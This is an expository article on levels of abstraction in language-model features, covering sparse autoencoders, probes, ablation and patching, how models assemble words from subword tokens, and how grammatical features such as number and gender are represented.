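# Levels of abstraction in the features of large language models: from tokens and grammar to concepts and judgements

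## What a feature is, and what makes one low-level or high-level

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Between input and output, it holds only long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what such networks compute, have found that some patterns in these numbers correspond to properties of the text, such as the script being Arabic, a noun being plural, or the passage being about the Golden Gate Bridge. They call such a pattern a feature. They describe features closely tied to the letters on the page as "low-level" and those far removed from them as "high-level" or "abstract", often without specifying which scale they mean.

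### How text passes through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a symbol, and sometimes it is only part of a letter. In the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), for example, the Arabic letter ث takes up two tokens. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, called its embedding.

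At every token position, the model keeps a running total, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding and then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Each part reads the residual stream by multiplying it with a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities for the next token. The stream itself does no computing, so whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

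Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head compares a query vector computed there with a key vector from that position and each earlier one. It turns the matches into weights and uses them to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give the example "We were sitting on the river bank": a high score between "river" and "bank" brings much of the value vector of "river" to the position of "bank", where it helps to distinguish the riverside from the financial institution. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, which has no attention, can only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance "Obama" after "Barack".

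The feed-forward part consists of neurons and handles each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, which sets how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds back to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

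### Why researchers look for directions

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things rather than each standing for one thing, as researchers had once hoped. In a one-layer model with 512 neurons, for example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, there is not even a reason to expect each dimension to stand for one thing, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it, and get a model with different values in each dimension but exactly the same behaviour.

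A direction in the space is a more promising candidate. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises from cases like this and describes an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. A neuron is then a special case, a direction that lies along one axis.

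Representing properties as directions also lets the model store more of them than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these extra directions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed it in a toy network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

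The drawback is interference, which is easy to calculate for the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If only one feature is on, at strength 1, its two neighbours get readings of 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) and the two far features get −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s, so the network recovers the right answer. But when two features that are not neighbours are both on at strength 1, each gets a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them gets 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. Most properties of text are rare in this way. Few passages are in Arabic, for example, and few concern any given bridge.

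Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how far results from such a small toy model apply to real models. Superposition is also not the only reason a neuron may respond to more than one situation, as a small example from Bricken and colleagues shows. In their example, one on/off neuron has to cover four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one of them, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8; if it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two situations, even without any crowding of directions. Both causes are reasons to look beyond single neurons.

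Researchers have not agreed on what such a direction must represent. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input (too loose, since "cat plus car" would qualify), any property that humans understand (too narrow, since a model may use properties people have no concept for), and any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network. They lean towards the last, though they concede that it is slightly circular. Most later work uses a less demanding definition, in which a feature is a direction in the activations that represents some property of the text.

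### The sparse autoencoder

If the directions are not the neurons, something has to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations out of a few ingredients from a large stock. Write x for an activation vector. In the basic form, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out with slightly different symbols, there are three steps:

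Encode: f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Decode: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The encoder, with its learned matrix W and offset b, computes one activation fᵢ for each of m features. ReLU keeps these activations at zero or above. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation, then adds the results and a constant c. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activation, and λ sets its weight. The directions are fixed at length 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. The m features together are called the dictionary, and m is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512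 neurons they studied.

A case with two dimensions and three features shows what the penalty does. Let the directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be (3, 4). Leave out the constants. There are two perfect reconstructions:

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4), with a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with a penalty of 5

The error is zero both times, so the third direction is better because its penalty is lower. The encoder has to learn to use that direction alone. The activation overlaps with the three directions by 3, 4 and 5, and switching on all three at those strengths would give (6, 8), twice the correct value. Many newer designs drop the penalty and instead limit how many features can be active. A TopK autoencoder, the type Solinsky and Pakhomov use, keeps only the k largest feature activations. With k = 1, the third direction is still the best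 choice here, since either of the first two alone would leave an error.

The autoencoder's loss does not measure meaning. Suppose that (1, 0) stood for "plural", (0, 1) for "noun" and (0.6, 0.8) for the two together in their usual proportion. The autoencoder would learn one feature, "plural noun", because using one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two, whether or not the model computes the two properties separately. The same penalty leads to feature splitting and absorption, in which narrow features replace general ones or take over some of their cases. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They do note that a second model, trained from a different random start, yielded very similar features.

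### Reading a feature and testing it

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions without names. To name a feature, researchers first run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that seemed to mark Arabic script, and also checked text on which it was less active. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 98% where the feature is strongly active but only 25% where it is barely active, so a reader who saw only the strongest examples would think the feature more specific to Arabic script than it is.

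Dictionaries soon grew too large for people to read, so language models took over naming the features. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, describe the standard method, which uses three models. The subject model is the one under study. An explainer model receives the texts that activate a feature most strongly, between five and twenty in the methods they compare, and writes a short description. An evaluator model then scores the description, for example by using it to sort texts that activate the feature from random ones. Some versions also give the explainer the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely as the next output. On Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts such dictionaries, feature 21576 from layer 15 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the label "Eiffel Tower", written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Such labels are guesses from examples and can miss what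 the examples have in common.

To use a probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, labels examples of it, and trains a simple classifier to read the property from the activations. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) probed four early language models for grammar and meaning, and found that the models' context-dependent vectors beat fixed word vectors mostly on the grammatical tasks. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in Pythia-70m, a very small open model, some of the features that mark plural nouns have no effect on the verb.

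To find out about use, one has to intervene. There are three common ways:

- **Ablation** removes a feature or component and looks for what changes. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural features from the subject of phrases like "the men in the park", the model went on with "is" where it would have written "are".
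- **Activation patching** copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One could run "the men in the park" and "the man in the park", copy the vector at "men" over the vector at "man", and let the second run continue. If the verb turns plural, the copied vector carried the number of the noun.
- **Steering** adds or strengthens a feature while the model runs. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value, and got continuations that fitted their reading of it.

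### Three meanings of "level"

People who call a feature high-level may mean that it sits late in the network, that it does not depend on particular wording, or that it covers a wide category. A feature can have any one of these properties without the others.

Independence from wording comes closest to what "abstract" suggests. Boggust and colleagues examined thousands of features and developed a vocabulary for describing them that also serves as a rough scale. The lowest level is the *symbol*, an exact string such as "color". The next is the *lexeme*, a word in all its forms, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring". The third is the *field*, anything that belongs to a conceptual domain, so "red" and "blue" count although neither is a form of "color". The scale could extend to ideas that no list of words captures. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use the example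 of backtracking in a chain of reasoning. The word "wait" can signal backtracking, but "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses it without that word, and "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word in a different sense.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how common high-level features are by drawing 1,000 features at random from a standard dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. For each feature, they took ten texts from different documents that strongly activated it. They counted the feature as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could account for. Only 17.2% of the features passed. The share is higher among features with a clear interpretation, because the sample also included features that nobody could explain.

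How broad a category is doesn't determine whether its feature is low-level or high-level. The Eiffel Tower is a category with one member, yet a feature for it is semantic if it also responds to "the iron tower that Paris put up for the 1889 World's Fair". (The label on Neuronpedia does not establish this; the feature might only detect the name.) "Plural noun" covers thousands of words, including "men", which has no plural ending, but it still tracks grammatical form. For example, "trousers" is plural and "a pair of trousers" is singular, although the garment is the same. Grammatical features also need not be tied to one language's spelling. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that, for most of the grammatical concepts it examined, several features were shared across nearly all the languages tested.

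| What decides whether the feature is active | Narrow category | Wide category |
|---|---|---|
| Characters or tokens | the string "54" | Arabic script |
| Grammatical form | the "-ing" form of "grow" | plural noun |
| Meaning | the Eiffel Tower | giving up one plan for another |

The remaining meaning is depth, which is the easiest to measure and the least informative by itself. Layer 15 is about halfway up Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and does not exist in Pythia-70m, which has six. However, before the first attention layer, the residual stream at a position depends only on that position's token, so a feature that needs evidence from several words cannot appear there. But features for single tokens can appear at any depth, because information from the embedding can persist to the end and the last layers have to predict a particular token.

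The habit of equating depth with abstraction comes from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced each feature's nine strongest activations in an image classifier back to the pixels that caused them. Layer 2 responded to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many poses. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, explicitly drew the parallel to language. They probed several models of the time and found that the embedding layer captured word form, the lower layers captured local syntax, and the upper layers captured links such as that between a pronoun and the noun it refers to. This led people to expect that language models, too, would progress from letters to grammar to ideas, layer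 by layer. The analogy is weak in one respect, because each layer of the 2013 image network received only the output of the layer beneath it, while every layer of a transformer receives a running total that can still contain the original token.

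## Single-token features and the assembly of words from pieces

The lowest-level features respond to one token and almost nothing else. They are the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether a text contains the token. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such features among 3.9 million from six models, ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Google's Gemma 2 9B. Many tokens are not whole words, so a model also has to assemble words from pieces, and several groups have traced how this happens.

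### Features for one token

Cho and colleagues listed the 20 tokens on which each feature is most active and computed two numbers from the list:

Gap ratio = (highest activation − second-highest activation) / highest activation

Lexical purity = slots taken by the most frequent token / 20

A feature counts as single-token if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its token starts with a space, which rules out pieces from the middle or end of a word. The gap ratio is the difference between the two highest activations divided by the highest, so activations of 10 and 6 give (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. Purity is the share of the 20 slots taken up by one token, so 14 slots give 14/20 = 0.7. In GPT-2 Small, 4,227 features meet the first two conditions, but only 364 meet all three.

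The name "single-token" is slightly misleading, because the purity count ignores capitalization and groups different forms of a word. One feature with a purity of 1.00 responds to "follow", "follows", "followed" and "following", so it counts as a lexeme rather than a symbol on Boggust and colleagues' scale. A feature for "Parks" even has "Recreation" among its top tokens.

Of the 364 features in GPT-2 Small, 331 (91%) are in layer 0, the first layer, and another 17 are in layer 1. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents each token's identity before attention moves information between positions. The features change abruptly between layers 0 and 1. In layer 0, 86.8% of features have no close match in the next layer, while in layer 1 only 16% have none. Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of each layer's dictionary with those of the next, on a scale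 from 0 (the two sets are at right angles) to 1 (they span the same space). Layers 0 and 1 score 0.26, and later pairs of adjacent layers score above 0.9.

Gemma 2 2B shows a similar break after layer 0, with a score of 0.23, though its later layers also resemble each other less than GPT-2's do. Unlike GPT-2's, its single-token features are not concentrated in layer 0, which has only 82 of the 2,626 (3%), and no layer has more than 6%. The method may explain part of this difference, because the Gemma count matches a feature's direction to a token's embedding instead of using the list of top tokens.

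### What happens when a single-token feature is missing

To test whether models use these features, Cho and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how the model's score for the token changed wherever the feature had been active. For comparison, they removed other features of similar strength from the same dictionary. They ran the test at every layer for seven combinations of model and dictionary, 208 layers in total. In 178 of those layers, the token's score fell significantly more than it did when the comparison features were removed.

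The falls, though significant, were typically small. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, Google's set of dictionaries, the median fall was 0.0024, against 0.00006 for the comparison features. The average fall grew with depth, from 0.02 in the first quarter of that model's layers to 0.26 in the last, but removing an early feature disturbed the layers after it about seven times as much as removing a late one. Because a model's scores at any position are for the *next* token, the test measures only how strongly a feature promotes a repetition of its own token. A model may use the token's identity for many other things.

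The results also depend on who trained the dictionary. Cho and colleagues found 627 pairs of features, one from the GemmaScope family of dictionaries and one from the community-trained BatchTopK family, for the same token at the same layer of the same model. Removing the BatchTopK feature changed the later layers almost twice as much, on average, as removing the GemmaScope one. For the token "al" at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removal lowered the score by 2.72 with BatchTopK and by 0.38 with GemmaScope. For tokens from code and mathematics, 93% of pairs affected about the same number of later layers, compared with only 29% for function words.

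The difference is larger for LlamaScope, a family of dictionaries for Llama models. After Cho and colleagues removed a LlamaScope feature, the token stayed within twice its former rank 96–98% of the time, so other features seem to make up for the loss. For most of the Gemma dictionaries, the rate was between 62% and 71%. But LlamaScope and the Gemma dictionaries were tested on different models, so the difference may come from the models rather than the dictionaries. The comparison between GemmaScope and BatchTopK is better evidence because the model stays the same.

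Neither way of finding single-token features tests whether a feature responds to *every* occurrence of its token. A feature that was active on "bank" only in texts about rivers could have a high gap ratio and a purity of 1. Bricken and colleagues described such token-in-context features in their one-layer model in 2023. The model's neurons come after an attention layer, so their activations can reflect both the token and the text before it. A token-in-context feature looks as low-level as a feature can be if judged only by its top tokens, but its activation also depends on text elsewhere in the passage.

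### From pieces to words

Tokenizers keep common words whole and cut rarer ones into pieces that often mean nothing by themselves. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). Researchers call the joining of such pieces inside a model detokenization, a term that comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), that paper reported neurons for "Libertarian", which was split into "Libert" and "arian". The model has to join the pieces at the last one, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so no earlier position has access to the whole word.

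In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vector at a word's last token represents the whole word. They first gave Llama 2 7B 10,000 English words of two to four tokens each and as many nonwords, made by shuffling the tokens of real words while keeping first tokens at the start and last tokens at the end. From the vector at the last token, a simple classifier could tell words from nonwords with 89% accuracy in layer 13, but its accuracy was only 61% from the second-to-last token. The earlier tokens of a real word also go together, so familiar combinations of tokens do not explain the result.

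Next, they split words that have their own token, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and looked up which token's embedding was closest to the vector at the last piece. In layer 15, it was the original word's embedding more than 80% of the time. When they instead introduced a typo, so that the tokenizer split the misspelled word, they still recovered the correct word in about 40% of cases.

Words without their own token need a different test because they have no embedding to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues prompted the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word in the prompt with the vector from its last piece. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. After training a small adjustment to these vectors, they added them to the vocabulary as new tokens, which shortened the input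 by 10.5% to 14.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

### The two stages of assembly

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find which parts of the model join the pieces of a word. They, too, split words that have their own token, so that the model's vector for the unsplit word can serve as the correct answer. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector at the last piece, taken two layers before the end. Canonicity also predicts the model's output. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token is the same as after the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

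They then paired splits that work with splits that fail. "po" + "or" works (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" fails (0.48), even though both end in the same piece. The difference must therefore come from the first piece, and only attention can carry that information to the last piece. Other pairs share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). In these pairs attention has nearly the same information to carry, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

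In Llama 2 7B, the decisive step happens in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero). Busigin and Pinter took that layer's attention output at the last piece of "po" + "or", a successful run, and copied it into the run on "err" + "or", whose final vector then resembled "poor". Over all 6,409 pairs of this kind, similarity to the word from the successful run rose from 0.44 to 0.69, which closed 53% of the gap to the successful run's own 0.91. The same intervention on ordinary word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only about 6% of the gap, so the effect is largely specific to joining pieces of a word.

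For pairs with the same first piece, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward part then combines it with the last piece. The signal is faint, as the three attention heads that matter most write vectors whose average similarity to the embedding of the whole word is only 0.053.

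Kaplan and colleagues had proposed a similar division of labour, but they describe the second stage as looking up the word in a store. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and, in about 5% of layers, removed the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little or no effect. Busigin and Pinter argue against a lookup because canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 when they scaled the feed-forward output of layer 1 from zero to full strength. They would expect retrieving a stored entry to produce a jump. Their result doesn't rule out a lookup, because they scaled the output after the neurons had computed it, and canonicity could rise just as smoothly if that output came from a lookup. Both experiments show that the feed-forward part is essential.

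Words with more pieces take more layers to assemble, but not proportionally more. Patching the last piece closes 80% of the gap by layer 2 in two-piece words, layer 5 in three-piece words and layer 6 in six-piece words. The middle pieces help by passing on information from the first. When Busigin and Pinter disrupted all the middle positions, canonicity fell by 9% in three-piece words and by 21% in five-piece words.

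They found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths, which correlated with how each model represents position. Some models add a separate learned vector to the input for each position in the text. Others build the distance between two tokens directly into the attention scores, most often with rotary encoding. The table gives the first layer at which a patch at the last piece closes 80% of the gap.

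| How the model represents position | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | Llama 2, Gemma 2, GPT-J, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| Penalty for distance (ALiBi) | BLOOM | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned vector for each position | two GPT-2 models, two OPT models, GPT-Neo | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Size, number of layers, tokenizer and training data do not separate the groups this way. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the preceding piece in one step, while the other models must first compute which position comes just before. They have not tested this explanation, which would require models that differ only in how they represent position.

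### How attention finds the right piece

Kamoda and colleagues studied this step in GPT-2 Small without running the model on any text. In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first attention layer is the sum of a token embedding e and a position vector p. Leaving aside some rescaling, the score that position i assigns to an earlier position j is

(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ) + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)

where the matrix W and the vector b come from the trained weights of one attention head. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, eᵢWeⱼ, depends only on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could compute it for any pair in the vocabulary.

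When the current token is "iens" and all 50,257 tokens are ranked by this term, the top two in head 7 are " sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top tokens include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so the same head also connects the parts of names. Head 1 instead gives higher scores to tokens identical to the current one. The terms that depend on position are larger for nearby tokens. Together, these terms direct attention to pieces that are both close to the current one and often occur with it.

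The analysis covers only first-layer attention in one model. It doesn't explain why attention doesn't join words that are already whole, and it can't show that the assembly finishes in that layer. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the residual stream at layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. GPT-2's first layer may pick out the right pieces long before the model has a usable vector for the word.

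### What becomes of the pieces

Once the last piece stands for the whole word, its original token becomes harder to detect. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict the current token and its neighbours from the vector at a single position. At most positions, the probes still worked after the early layers, but at the last token of a name they soon failed to identify both that token and the ones before it. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon could not recover either "Star" or "Wars" from the vector at "Wars". The same happens with ordinary words made of several tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and interpret it as a trace of the model combining the tokens into a single unit.

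They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of tokens. At each position in the sequence, they used the probes to predict the tokens one and two places back, and measured how much the probability of the correct token dropped between layers 1 and 9. They also included the drop for the last token itself. The score is the average of these drops, with drops for tokens before the sequence counted as negative. A two-token name has five terms. If the last token's own drop is 0.8, the drop for the first token is 0.7 and the three drops for tokens before the name are 0.1 each, the score is (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3)/5 = 0.24.

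Feucht and colleagues used the score to extract a list of units from 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama 2, 44.9% of the sequences on the list were words or names made of several tokens, but the list contained fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary has four times as many tokens, only 5% of the listed sequences were multi-token words or names, though the list included phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". The score is therefore of little use for listing a model's vocabulary, though they tested only these two models.

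"Erasure" is also too strong a word if it suggests that the information is gone. In Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, Llama 2 7B usually wrote out all the pieces of a word from the vector at the last piece, so that vector must still determine the spelling. Feucht and colleagues' linear probes test for the tokens in the form they have elsewhere, so the probes' failure shows that the model has changed that form.

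### When the assembly fails

Sometimes a model treats the last piece of a split word as the start of a different word. Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" in two ways. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama 2 7B predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the unsplit word. After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". Similarly, it predicts "ights" after "show" + "n", as in "nights", and "ation" after "media" + "n", as in "nation".

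A split that looks sensible to a person can still fail. The model does much better with "shown" split as "sh" + "own", whose pieces are not meaningful parts of the word, than as "show" + "n", which separates the verb from its ending. But splitting off an ending doesn't always do harm, since Kaplan and colleagues recovered most words split like "eat" + "ing". The failures that Busigin and Pinter describe in detail come from words with an especially large difference between their best and worst split, so they show what failure looks like but not how common it is.

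When a model fails to assemble a word from its pieces, it can also fail to retrieve facts about it. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B for the capitals of countries whose names have their own token. It answered 95% correctly with the names intact and 88% with the names split in two. When the researchers also removed the feed-forward outputs that carried the country's name, accuracy dropped to 41%. Removing the same number of random outputs reduced it only to 74%, so most of the drop came from losing the name.

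A probe can distinguish failed splits from successful ones in a model's early layers. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the vectors in each group at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, and used the difference between the averages as a probe. Given one successful and one failed split that were not used to build it, the probe ranks them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words in Wikipedia sentences. The task is easier than it would be in practice because it leaves out the middle three fifths of splits. Across the twelve models, accuracy ranges from 76% to 94% for isolated words and from 86% to 99% for words in sentences.

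These results apply to words that the tokenizer would normally keep whole. Rare words, technical terms and many names are always split, so Busigin and Pinter had to exclude them because there is no unsplit version for comparison. In Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, the model did not correctly repeat 22.6% of such words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no unit for these words, but the prompt may also have failed to elicit words that the model did represent.

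## Features for grammar

A grammatical feature has to respond to a word's form or its role in the sentence, even when the word itself changes. For example, a feature for plural nouns should respond to "men" and "keys" but not to "goes", which also ends in "s". Role is harder to test because the same word can fill several roles. The subject of the verb still to come is the dog in "The dog that the cat sees" and the cat in "The cat that the dog sees". The verb can be used to check which noun is the subject. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes 32,000 prompts in which changing the subject requires a different verb, but changing a distracting noun does not.

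These models process text from left to right, so a feature can depend only on the current word and those before it. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that "houses" is a verb in "The city houses ten thousand people" and a plural noun in "The city houses are smaller than the country houses". Both sentences begin with the same three words, so no feature at the third word can distinguish the verb from the noun.

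### Parse trees as distances

Linguists often draw the grammar of a sentence as a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree. "Chef" is only one link away, because the chef was out of food. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether these distances could be read from the word vectors of ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018.

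Their structural probe multiplies every word vector h by a matrix B. Using sentences that people had parsed, they trained B to make the following hold as closely as possible for every pair of words i and j:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j in the tree

The language model stays fixed. To see what B does, suppose that the vectors have only three numbers: (0, 0, 0) for "was", (1, 0, 3) for "chef" and (1, 1.73, 1) for "store", and that training has produced a B that drops the third number, which is unrelated to grammar.

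| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 1 | 1 + 0 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| chef, store | 3 | 0 + 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| store, was | 4 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Before the multiplication, "store" is closer to "was" than "chef" is. Afterwards, the squared distances between the three words match their distances in the tree. The step from "was" to "chef" is at right angles to the step from "chef" to "store", so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up to the squared distance from "was" to "store". Unsquared distances could not fit every tree. If a word had three neighbours, each one link away from it and two links from each other, every neighbour would have to lie directly opposite both of the others, which is impossible.

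Linking the words that are closest together then gives a tree. A second probe fits the squared length of each transformed vector to the word's depth in the tree, which shows which end of a link depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, which included ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's vector does not depend on its context. The trees were imperfect. In examples from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of the work, the probe kept the subject and verb close together despite several nouns between them, but it also attached "the" to a verb, which a proper parser would never do. The distances also do not show what kind of relation each link represents. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) aims to add this information.

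### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Because researchers train a probe on labelled examples, its accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. If a vector identifies the word "walk", for instance, a probe can memorize that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the model represents nothing about verbs.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary is randomly given one of the data's 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps it in every sentence. These tags have no connection to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results, in per cent, for the ELMo layer just above the lowest.

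| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as accurate on random labels. For links in the parse tree, the control task attaches each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, again choosing at random for each word. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% of the real links right and 93.0% of the random ones. Its accuracy on real links is therefore weak evidence that the vectors contain grammar.

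Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible solution is pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe was the least selective, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity shows that the probe would have scored well even if the grammar were absent from the vectors, but the grammar may still be there.

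Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe in this setting could succeed by recognizing the position in the chain of reasoning, so the paper's control task assigns random labels to positions.

### Number, gender and tense in 23 languages

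A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, but finding the grammatical features in its dictionary usually requires them. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, whose training text was mostly English, and of Aya 23 8B, which was built for 23 languages. They used annotated sentences in those languages and kept the concepts that were annotated in at least six languages, including number, gender and tense.

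For each concept in each language, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe on a sentence's activations, summed over all its tokens. They then estimated how much each dictionary feature affected the probe's output and kept the 32 features with the largest effects. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Different concepts shared fewer features, 13.9% on average, although masculine and singular shared 40.6%. The researchers attribute this larger overlap to words such as the French "il", which is both masculine and singular.

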